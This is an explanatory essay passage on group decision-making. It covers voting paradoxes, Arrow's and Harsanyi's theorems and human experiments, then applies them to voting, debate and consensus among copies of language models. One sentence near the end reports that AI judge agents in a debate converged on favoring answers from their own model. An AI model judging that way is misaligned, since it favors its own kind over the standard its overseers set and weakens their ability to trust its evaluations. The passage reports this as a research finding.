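Groups can also be inconsistent in their beliefs. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) gives the example of a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| Judge | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
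| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the court as a whole accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. If each of the three judges were equally likely to accept or reject each premise, independently, the dilemma would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of judgments, or about 9% of cases.

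The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the verdict, or by voting only on the verdict. In this case the defendant is liable under the first procedure and not under the second.

Which procedure is more accurate depends on the facts. Suppose each judge has an independent 70% chance of being right about each premise. If the defendant really is liable, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the verdict. But if there was a breach and no valid contract, voting on the premises wrongly finds the defendant liable 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the verdict. A court that particularly wants to avoid wrongly finding defendants liable might therefore prefer to vote on the verdict, even though it would have no agreed reasons to give.

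### Arrow's theorem

Both problems arise under majority voting, but other rules have problems too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of members' rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
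- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

Mossel gives a short proof for a simplified case in which the group uses the same rule for every pair of options. Suppose at least two members, 1 and 2, can influence the result. Ask everyone whether they prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A. On the first question, choose the other members' answers so that member 1's vote decides the result. On the second, choose them so that member 2's vote decides it. On the third, member 1 gives the opposite of their own second answer, and everyone else gives the opposite of their own first answer.

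Each person has now given at least one yes and one no, so nobody has a cyclical ranking, however member 1 answers the first question and member 2 the second. The group's third answer is already fixed, so these two members can make its first two answers match it, which creates a cycle. The group is sure to avoid a cycle only if the result depends on one person.

Many voting methods avoid cycles by letting the group's choice between two options depend on how members rank the other options. In the Borda count, for example, each voter gives four points to their favorite of four options, three to the next and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 15 voters in which option *z* beats option *x* by 52 points to 51. If one voter who prefers *x* to *z* rearranges the other options in their ranking, *x* wins by 52 to 51, even though no voter has changed their preference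 between *x* and *z*.

List and Pettit proved a similar theorem for judgments. No procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions, gives members equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

### Adding up utilities

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, which carry no information about how strongly people feel. Suppose the three partners could measure this on a common scale.

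| Partner | Large | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Paul | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Vera | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **13** | **16** | **18** |

The firm would now rank no office first, a small office second and a large one last. Totals can't form a cycle, because one number can't be both larger and smaller than another. But it is hard to know whether Nina's 10 means the same as Paul's.

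In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a coherent group must in effect add up utilities. He assumed that each member's preferences satisfy expected-utility theory, that the group's do too, and that the group respects its members' unanimous preferences. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

This result requires members to agree on probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Suppose winning is worth 1 to either man, losing is worth −3 and not fighting is worth 0. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6, from fighting. But one will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will add up to −2.

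If the two men's utilities are weighted equally, no single estimate of the odds would make the duel worthwhile for the pair. A weighted sum of members' expected utilities equals the group's expected utility only if everyone uses the same probabilities. When members' probabilities differ, the group may have to choose between coherence and respecting a unanimous preference. Here it should probably overrule the preference, because the two men agree to the duel only because they hold beliefs that can't both be right.

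### Do groups make fewer inconsistent choices?

These theorems show what can go wrong when members are consistent, but real people often aren't. One test of consistency is whether people choose a stochastically dominated option. Such an option is no more likely than the alternative to pay at least any given amount, and for some amounts it is less likely. Anyone who prefers more money to less should avoid it, whatever their attitude to risk.

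Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this with six hidden cards on each side of a screen. In one of two equally likely states of the world, four cards on the left and all six on the right were black. In the other, two cards on the left and none on the right were black. Participants saw one card from the left, which was then put back, and chose a side for a second draw that could earn them money.

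If black cards pay and the first card is black, the chance of the better state is 2/3 by Bayes' theorem. The right side then has a 6/9 chance of paying, and the left side has a 5/9 chance (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). After a white card, the left side is better, with a 4/9 chance compared with 3/9 for the right. The experimenters announced which color would pay only after the first draw, so that the card wouldn't feel like a win or a loss.

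In a simpler version, other participants learned that the chance of the better state was 2/3 but still had to work out the value of each side. At the end of their sessions, participants in both versions chose once between a 5/9 and a 6/9 chance of winning $2.

| Version | Errors alone | In pairs | In trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from a card, all cases | 29.4% | 24.3% | 9.2% |
| Learn from a card, first card of the paying color | 18.8% | 15.4% | 7.5% |
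| Told that the chance is 2/3 | 30.2% | 23.0% | Not tested |
| Choose between 5/9 and 6/9 | 8.7% | 3.0% | 0% |

In every comparison, larger groups made fewer errors. When participants had to learn from a card, pairs did better than individuals, but not significantly so, while trios did significantly better than both. The zero error rate in the last row is weaker evidence, because it comes from 21 trios making one choice each. Even if trios had the same error rate as individuals, all 21 would choose correctly about 15% of the time.

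Voting can't explain all of the trios' success at learning from a card. With the individual error rates, a majority vote among three people would be wrong about 22% of the time. If truth wins, meaning the group is right whenever at least one member is, the error rate would be about 4%. The trios' error rate was between the two, so some correct members probably persuaded a mistaken majority. Pairs were wrong much more often than the roughly 10% expected if truth wins.

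People made more errors when they were told the probability, even though they no longer needed to apply Bayes' theorem. Compared with cases where the first card was the paying color, which had the same correct choice and odds, errors rose from 18.8% to 30.2% among individuals and from 15.4% to 23.0% among pairs. Only the increase among individuals was statistically significant.

Charness and colleagues suggest that people who see a card of the paying color may overreact and think the better state is almost certain, which would lead them to the correct side. But the same overreaction should also help after a card of the other color, and individuals got those cases wrong 39.9% of the time. Charness and colleagues say the result needs replication.

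### Discussion and voting can have opposite effects

In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) separated the effects of discussion and voting. The 156 students made choices alone, then either in groups of three or alone again, and finally alone. The answers that members gave separately before their group met showed what a majority vote without discussion would have produced.

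In some choices, the dominated option looked better at first glance. For example, one lottery offered a 20% chance of €35, a 5% chance of €30 and a 15% chance of €5. Another offered a 25% chance of €35, a 10% chance of €10 and a 5% chance of €5. The second is better, but someone who looks only at the prizes might prefer the first because it includes €30.

Before joining groups that used majority rule, students deciding alone chose the better lottery 43% of the time. A simple vote on their first answers would have chosen it 42% of the time, but the groups chose it 64% of the time. When the members decided alone again, they still chose it 62% of the time. Students who never joined a group also improved, from 43% to 56%, so some of the improvement came from practice. The improvement beyond that was concentrated in the almost 40% of groups where someone made an argument based on dominance.

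Expected-utility theory also imposes conditions that are harder to defend in an argument. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Since this divides both expected utilities by four, a coherent person should still prefer the $3,000 option. Many people switch to the $4,000 option, a pattern economists call the common-ratio effect.

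Working in pairs doesn't seem to prevent inconsistency. *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 1999) found that pairs were inconsistent in almost the same way as individuals. With one exception, it found no evidence that taking part in a pair made people more consistent. *Teams Take the Better Risks* (Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh, 1999) also found almost no evidence that teams followed expected-utility theory better than individuals.

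Majority voting can make groups less consistent than their members. Suppose one member chooses the safe option in both versions of the problem, one chooses the risky option in both, and the third switches from safe to risky. Two of the three are consistent, but the group votes for the safe option in the first version and the risky one in the second. Baillon and colleagues calculate that if 30% of people always choose the safe option, 30% always choose the risky one and 40% switch from safe to risky, then 57% of three-person groups will switch.

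In their experiment, this kind of switching also rose among students assigned to majority-rule groups, from 39% of choices made alone to 56% of group choices, then fell to 43% when the students chose alone again. A vote on their original answers would have produced about 50%. Discussion had no detectable additional effect on switching, so voting seems to account for much of the increase.

Irrelevant options can also influence groups more than individuals. Kugler and colleagues describe a hiring experiment in which adding an inferior candidate changed preferences between the other two, more so in groups than in individuals.

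### Different goals and random mistakes

Adding members can make a group more or less consistent, depending on why they disagree. In one kind of group, everyone has the same true ranking of three options, but each comparison a person makes has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. In another, people make no mistakes but are equally likely to have any of the six rankings. The table shows how often majority preferences form a cycle in each kind of group.

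| Members | One person | Three | Eleven | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same goals, random mistakes | 16% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Different goals, no mistakes | 0% | 6% | 8% | 9% |

If members share goals and make independent mistakes, a group can correct for those mistakes by collecting more separate judgments and voting on each comparison. Discussion can also help if the correct answer is easy to demonstrate. But if most members make the same mistake, a large group's choices may be perfectly consistent and still favor the worse option.

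If members want different things, recruiting more people with the same mix of preferences won't remove the conflict. They could instead agree on a procedure, such as a fixed order of votes or weights for different interests, before they know who will benefit from it. The disagreement will remain, and some members will still dislike the result. Members who share goals but hold different beliefs should compare their evidence before deciding how to vote.

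A group can find out which problem it has by asking members to repeat their comparisons separately, some time later. Random mistakes will tend to change each time, while differences in goals should mostly remain. Stable disagreement could also come from different beliefs, so the group should ask members what result they expect from each option as well as which they prefer.

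## Voting among copies of a language model

A group whose members share goals and make independent mistakes becomes more consistent as it collects more votes. Copies of a language model seem like an ideal group of this kind. A language model writes text piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random from the more likely candidates. Two running copies (instances) of the same model can therefore answer a question differently, even though they have learned the same things and have the same tendencies.

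Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a simple way to use the randomness in a model's answers. They had a model write out its reasoning before answering, repeated the prompt to collect 40 answers, and took the most common one. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They expected different lines of correct reasoning to reach the same answer, and faulty ones to end more often in different wrong answers.

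The copies never see one another's answers, so they form a nominal group, and any effect of voting comes only from the rule for combining their answers. Voting helps if the copies make different mistakes, but a bias leads them to make the same one.

### Biases in a single instance

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten recent models on questions about fictional people and events that they had to research with a search tool. In an anchoring test, the first page of results included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and only their order varied. In a sunk-cost test, a model started with a record of either ten fruitless searches or ten neutral ones of about the same length, and the researchers measured how often it switched to a more productive line of search. In a third test, the user suggested a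 wrong answer.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers when the wrong document came first (points) | Fall in switching after fruitless searches (points) | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 15 | −2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5 | 42 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66 | 0 | 21.5 |

The models had very different weaknesses. GLM-5's anchoring effect was small partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of those trials. For most models, the anchoring effect nearly vanished when they received all the evidence in full, but this both removed the need to search and changed how the evidence appeared.

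The sunk-cost result may have little to do with reluctance to waste effort. Describing the earlier searches as someone else's work made no detectable difference, whereas Staw's students invested more in a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. A model might keep searching for names from a dead end simply because the record is full of them.

Voting does little to reduce a bias when copies of a model nearly always give the same answer. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models with random word choice turned off. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. A hundred copies would have given nearly identical answers, so a vote among them would have had the same bias. Instructions against bias greatly reduced the preference for the first option but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points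 on problems involving judgment biases such as anchoring.

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) measured framing and eight other biases in eight older models. The framing bias averaged 0.34 to 0.44 on a scale with a maximum of 1. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so they overstate the bias if a model leaned one way in some scenarios and the opposite way in others. Adding a neutral user message before the question increased the measured bias in seven of the eight models. Copies that share a conversation would also share this effect.

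### The same choice in two wordings

Suppose a model choosing between a sure option and a gamble picks the sure option 60% of the time when the wording describes gains and 40% of the time when it describes losses. Two answers to the same wording will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and one answer to each wording will disagree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). These rates are so close that a user who saw the model change its answer could hardly tell whether the wording or chance was responsible.

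Now suppose a majority of several copies decides. The binomial arithmetic is the same as for juries.

| Votes | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Repeats of one wording disagree | Different wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 4% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Voting reduces random variation in the choices but amplifies the bias that the copies share. The framing effect grows from 20 percentage points with one copy to 51 with 11 votes and 96 with 101. Someone who tested the 101-vote system by repeating one prompt would find it very reliable, even though its choices almost always depend on the wording.

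The bias grows here because the wording changes which option most copies prefer. As with juries, a vote among many copies would shrink the bias if most copies preferred the same option under both wordings.

### How much of a model's error is noise

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into squared bias and variance, a measure of noise. In the two-wording example, if the sure option is scored as 1 and the gamble as 0, one copy has an average score of 0.4 under the loss wording. If the sure option is correct, the copy's squared bias is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36, and its variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. These add up to 0.6, the chance of a wrong answer.

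Hägele and colleagues tested ensembles by collecting 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each answer gave a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change, as the formula for averages predicts.

A majority vote can be more biased than an average. Under the loss wording, averaging 11 answers leaves the squared bias at 0.36, but taking a majority vote of 11 raises it to 0.57 because most copies favor the wrong option.

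Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is different from incoherence in expected-utility theory. Across the two wordings, this share falls from 48% for one copy to 4% for a vote of 101. The vote looks much more coherent on this measure, but its choices contradict each other across wordings 96% of the time. Voting has only replaced variance with bias, and the error rate is still 50%.

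They found that variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half had a higher share of variance but similar accuracy. As models got larger, this share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest ones was noisy. Long, difficult tasks might therefore have the most noise for voting to remove. But those tasks often involve actions such as sending an email, which a system can't take 32 times and then average.

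Other experiments found much less noise. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested up to 30 copies of 13 fairly small models. When the models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, each model's bias on individual questions accounted for about 87% of its squared error. Averaging the answers of five copies reduced the typical error by only about 6%, and averaging 30 reduced it barely any further.

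Stronger models can also repeat their mistakes. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer all five times they were asked on 89% to 95% of 1,037 law-school admission questions, and they usually repeated their answer even when it was wrong. Taking the majority answer corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answer wrong. Small models changed their answers more often and gained 3.9 to 4.9 points from voting.

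It is unclear whether reasoning makes voting more useful. Most of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models answered before explaining, and voting changed their accuracy by a point or less. The two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points, but they differed from the rest in other ways too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, made a cleaner comparison by turning reasoning on and off in the same models. On open-ended questions, the models gave 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. This can fit with Hägele's results, because variance can shrink and still become a larger share of the error if bias shrinks more.

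### Why more votes can lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that accuracy sometimes rose and then fell as they collected more votes from GPT-3.5. They attributed this to a mix of easy questions, where a model's most common answer is right, and hard questions, where it is wrong.

Suppose 60% of the questions on a two-choice test are easy, and a copy of the model is right 85% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones. One copy will get 67.0% of the test right. Accuracy rises to 70.4% with three votes and 71.1% with five, then falls to 70.9% with seven. As more votes are added, it approaches 60%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones.

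Accuracy peaks because voting finishes improving the easy questions before it finishes spoiling the hard ones. If *p* is the chance that one copy is right and *K* is an odd number of votes, adding two votes changes the chance of a correct majority by

C(*K*, (*K* + 1)/2) × (2*p* − 1) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^((*K* + 1)/2)

where C(*K*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* votes out of *K*. The middle term makes the change positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. In the last term, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.1275 for easy questions and 0.24 for hard ones, so the improvement fades faster than the damage. If α is the share of easy questions and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of being right on easy and hard ones, Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of votes is

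*K*\* = 2 × log[α(2*p*₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2*p*₂))] / log[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]

This gives 5.2 here, which matches the peak at five votes.

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected at least 64 answers from each of two small models to each of 198 GPQA questions. Voting raised one model's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. It raised the other's from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered its accuracy on 65.7% of them. Some of these losses must have been small, since a model that is right 5% of the time on a question has only 5 points to lose. The largest loss was 47 points, while accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 points.

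Copies of a model can agree on a wrong answer just because they all tend to prefer it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated a model's preferences on each question from some of its runs, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. For GPT-4.1, the simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on competition math. For five openly available models, they reproduced essentially all of it.

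This makes it hard to detect a bad vote from the answers alone. Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test reliably beat a plain majority vote.

### Asking the question in different words

When copies of a model answer the same prompt, their votes differ only because of the model's randomness, while rewording the prompt also lets the votes vary with the wording. Suppose a model prefers a sure option to a gamble 80% of the time when the outcomes are described as gains, but only 40% of the time when the same outcomes are described as losses. If many copies vote on a single wording, the majority will choose the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. If half of the copies see each wording, about 60% of all the votes will go to the sure option, so it will win whichever wording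 the user started with.

In the original example, with rates of 60% and 40%, pooling the wordings gives an even split. This removes the framing effect, but the choice becomes nearly random, so repeated votes will disagree about half the time. A rule that picks the sure option unless the gamble wins by a wide margin would make the system more consistent, but it wouldn't show that the sure option is better.

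Pooling also works only if the new wordings change the frame. Eleven prompts about how many people a program will save all have the same frame, even if no two share a sentence.

Varying the prompt seems to have helped in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which used three prompt set-ups with the same model to identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each set-up's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any set-up alone. Repeating the best set-up three times might have brought some of the same gain.

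*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that voting across eight orders of the answer options gave only limited correction. In reproductions of the Jev model, answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were right 30% to 66% of the time. A model can give the same wrong answer in every order because of a mistake unrelated to order.

### Mixing different models

Models from different companies often make similar errors, although using several of them seems likely to add more variety than rewording a prompt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.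 The most accurate models may therefore add the least to one another on a panel.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At that correlation, averaging nine judges reduces noise only about as much as averaging 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and it did worse than its best member on two similar tasks. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

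Even a larger panel may not beat its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting provides no way to tell which answer is right.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining five models of similar size from different developers worked better for rough numerical estimates than for questions with definite answers. On the questions with definite answers, the models' vote was 7.8 points more accurate than the average member but 2.5 points less accurate than the best. On the estimates, the combined answer was off by a factor of about 28 on average, compared with about 63 for the best model alone. Averaging lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, unlike voting, which takes no account of how far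 a wrong answer is from the truth.

The correlation between copies' errors doesn't determine whether voting will help. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a theorem that a large vote will be wrong whenever something the voters share lowers each one's chance of being right below half. Suppose copies are right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 55% of the time on the rest. The correlation between their errors is 0.21, but a large vote will get every question right. If the rates are 90% and 45%, the correlation is almost the same, at 0.23, but a large vote will get only half of the questions right.

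The same reasoning applies to framing, which these studies of mixed panels did not measure. Suppose half the votes in a large panel come from the model that picks the sure option 60% of the time for gains and 40% for losses, and half come from a second model. If the second model picks the sure option 70% of the time under both wordings, the combined rates are 65% and 55%, so the panel will choose the sure option either way. If the second model's rate is 50% under both wordings, the combined rates are 55% and 45%, so the panel's choice will still depend on the wording. The second model has no framing effect in either case, so a developer would need to know which option it favors, as well as how biased it is, before adding it to the panel.

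## Discussion among language-model agents

A vote can't correct a mistake that most copies of a model make, because the copies never see one another's reasoning. Discussion might, if a copy with the right answer can show the others where they went wrong. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, turned this idea into a procedure. Each participant, or agent, is a running copy of a language model. In its usual form, the debate works like this:

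1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a revised answer.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, and a majority vote on their last answers decides.

One of Du's problems described a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent used trial and error and got a total of 225 gems, and another correctly calculated 595. After reading the other agent's solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. After another exchange, they agreed on 595.

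Three copies of ChatGPT that debated their answers got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for one agent. On grade-school math, the figures were 85%, 81% and 77%, but the gap between debate and voting is uncertain because the margins of error are about 4 points. The debating agents also had the advantage of more computation, since they answered every question more than once.

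### Debate and voting at equal cost

In a later, fairer test of voting, *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven test sets, then compared a vote on their first answers with the result of a debate. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, one agent averaged 72.1%, a two-round debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. Voting scored higher than debate with both models, although it used five answers per question and the debate used 15.

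With the Qwen model, voting's lead over debate came entirely from arithmetic. Voting got 99% of the sums right and debate got 76%, but across the other six test sets voting scored 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With the Llama model, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 openly available models. They compared a debate in which three agents each answered three times with a vote among nine separate answers, so both methods used the same number of answers.

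| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school math | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on commonsense questions was statistically significant. Debate also required agents to process 3.4 times as much text, because they reread one another's answers. In an earlier version of the comparison, debate scored 1.8 points lower, before Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates exceeded the amount of text some models could take in. Similar faults could have made debate look worse in other experiments.

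Other comparisons also found little advantage for debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses canceling out. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), debate came out 1.3 points ahead for the same running time, a difference within the margin of error. No arrangement of a small model in that experiment did as well as a single answer from a larger one.

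### Agreement without better answers

Choi and colleagues explain debate's weak results with a model in which agents count answers but don't evaluate reasons. Each agent has points for every possible answer, and its probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of its points. After each round, the agent adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose five agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If four of them answer correctly, each agent then has seven of its ten points on the right answer, and its chance rises to 70%. It falls to 50% if only two answer correctly. On average three will be right, so the expected chance after the exchange is still 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In the experiments, agents' average accuracy did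 stay roughly level from round to round.

Debate can therefore make answers more alike without making them more accurate, which loses the benefit of having several opinions. If the five agents always ended up unanimous and their average accuracy stayed at 60%, the group would be right 60% of the time, compared with 68% for a majority vote on their original answers.

The model leaves out members' ability to recognize a correct argument, which is why the correct answer prevails in some human groups. To see how much this could matter, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer once they had given it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in an ordinary debate. Real systems have no answer key, but the result shows how much accuracy falls when agents abandon correct answers during debate.

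### When discussion corrects errors

Ferreira and colleagues found that agents corrected more mistakes than they introduced during discussion, and that nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But a vote among nine separate answers from the same mix of models was about one percentage point more accurate than debate.

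Some of the improvement after discussion may come from agents having a second try at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with having agents revise their own answers without seeing anyone else's. On a set of hard academic questions, revising alone matched or beat debate for all three models tested. Comparing only the answers before and after debate would have made this improvement look like an effect of discussion.

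*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debating a weaker agent could make a stronger one less accurate, and that longer debates sometimes reduced accuracy further. Debate seems most useful when agents make different mistakes and can check a proposed answer, as with the gems in Du's example, and least useful when they mainly respond to how many others agree.

### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

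Most of these tests measured accuracy, so they can't show whether discussion strengthens a bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) studied this with choices that have no right answer. In one task, agents chose between the symbols O and I. In another, they assigned jobs to a person with a male or a female name. After each round, they saw the others' choices, without any reasons, and chose again.

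Okawa adapted a model that physicists developed to explain how atoms in a magnet line up. If one option counts as +1 and the other as −1, the group's average choice *m* changes as follows, apart from random variation:

*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(λ*z* × *m*(*t*) + *b*) / *T*]

Here *z* is the number of other agents each agent sees, λ is how strongly it conforms to them, and *b* is its own preference. *T* is the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

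Suppose *b*/*T* is 0.1, so that agents choosing separately pick the favored option 55% of the time. If λ*z*/*T* is 0.5, discussion raises this share to only about 60%. If λ*z*/*T* is 2, the share rises to 65%, 80% and 93% over three exchanges and levels off at 98%. The threshold between these two patterns is λ*z*/*T* = 1, because each exchange multiplies a small imbalance by about λ*z*/*T*. The threshold is less sharp in small groups because of random variation.

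The experiments broadly fit the model. At low temperatures, even weak preferences led to near-unanimous choices, often within a few rounds. Consensus was weaker when each agent saw fewer of the others, and when groups mixed different language models. With three copies of one language model, the final average choice ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 as Okawa varied the agents' built-in preference. With one copy each of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2.

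Low temperature increases conformity, but it also makes each agent more likely to choose its favorite option when alone. In the model, before any discussion, an agent with a preference of 0.1 for an option picks it 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.1. The growth in bias between rounds is therefore better evidence of a group effect. This may not apply to every model, since Okawa estimated a negative λ for GPT models on the job task, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices.

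Okawa found similar patterns in two more realistic tasks. Ten agents recommending investments converged on US stocks, and six agents judging models' answers converged on favoring those from their own model. At low temperatures, the investments earned less and the judgments agreed less with people's. A preference for US stocks isn't necessarily a mistake, but judges who favor their own model's answers aren't applying the standard they are supposed to.

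### How group size changes a bias

Bias can also appear in a group whose members start out neutral. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) showed this with a coordination game. Randomly paired agents each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and play continued until nearly everyone used the same word.

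Running thousands of language models would have been too expensive. With two words and five encounters, however, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, including an empty one. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated populations with those probabilities. They tested four models on 11 pairs of words and found three ways in which groups departed from individuals:

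- Groups could amplify a preference. Llama agents that leaned toward "Mexican" over "American" settled on it more often as a group than they chose it individually.
- Groups could create a preference. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favored "African".
- Groups could reverse a preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

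Larger groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" more often. They did so 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and virtually always with 1,000. For other models and words, the number of agents needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two to about 10,000.

A group of agents can develop a bias even if each agent starts out neutral, because the agents may not respond neutrally to experience. Suppose an agent with no memories picks each of two words half the time, but after hearing both words equally often it picks the second 55% of the time. In a group of three, a few chance matches usually settle which word the group adopts before this preference matters. In a group of 1,000, chance averages out and the small preference decides the result. Testing agents one at a time, without any history, would miss this preference.

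These groups earned points for agreeing, not for finding a correct answer, so converging on one word was a success, and the bias lay only in which word they chose. The prompt also asked the model to predict what "Player 1" would do, which may differ from what the model would choose for itself. In a smaller test where agents could add short justifications, bias still appeared and grew with group size, but Flint and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the reversals also appear.

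### A chair who makes decisions more consistent

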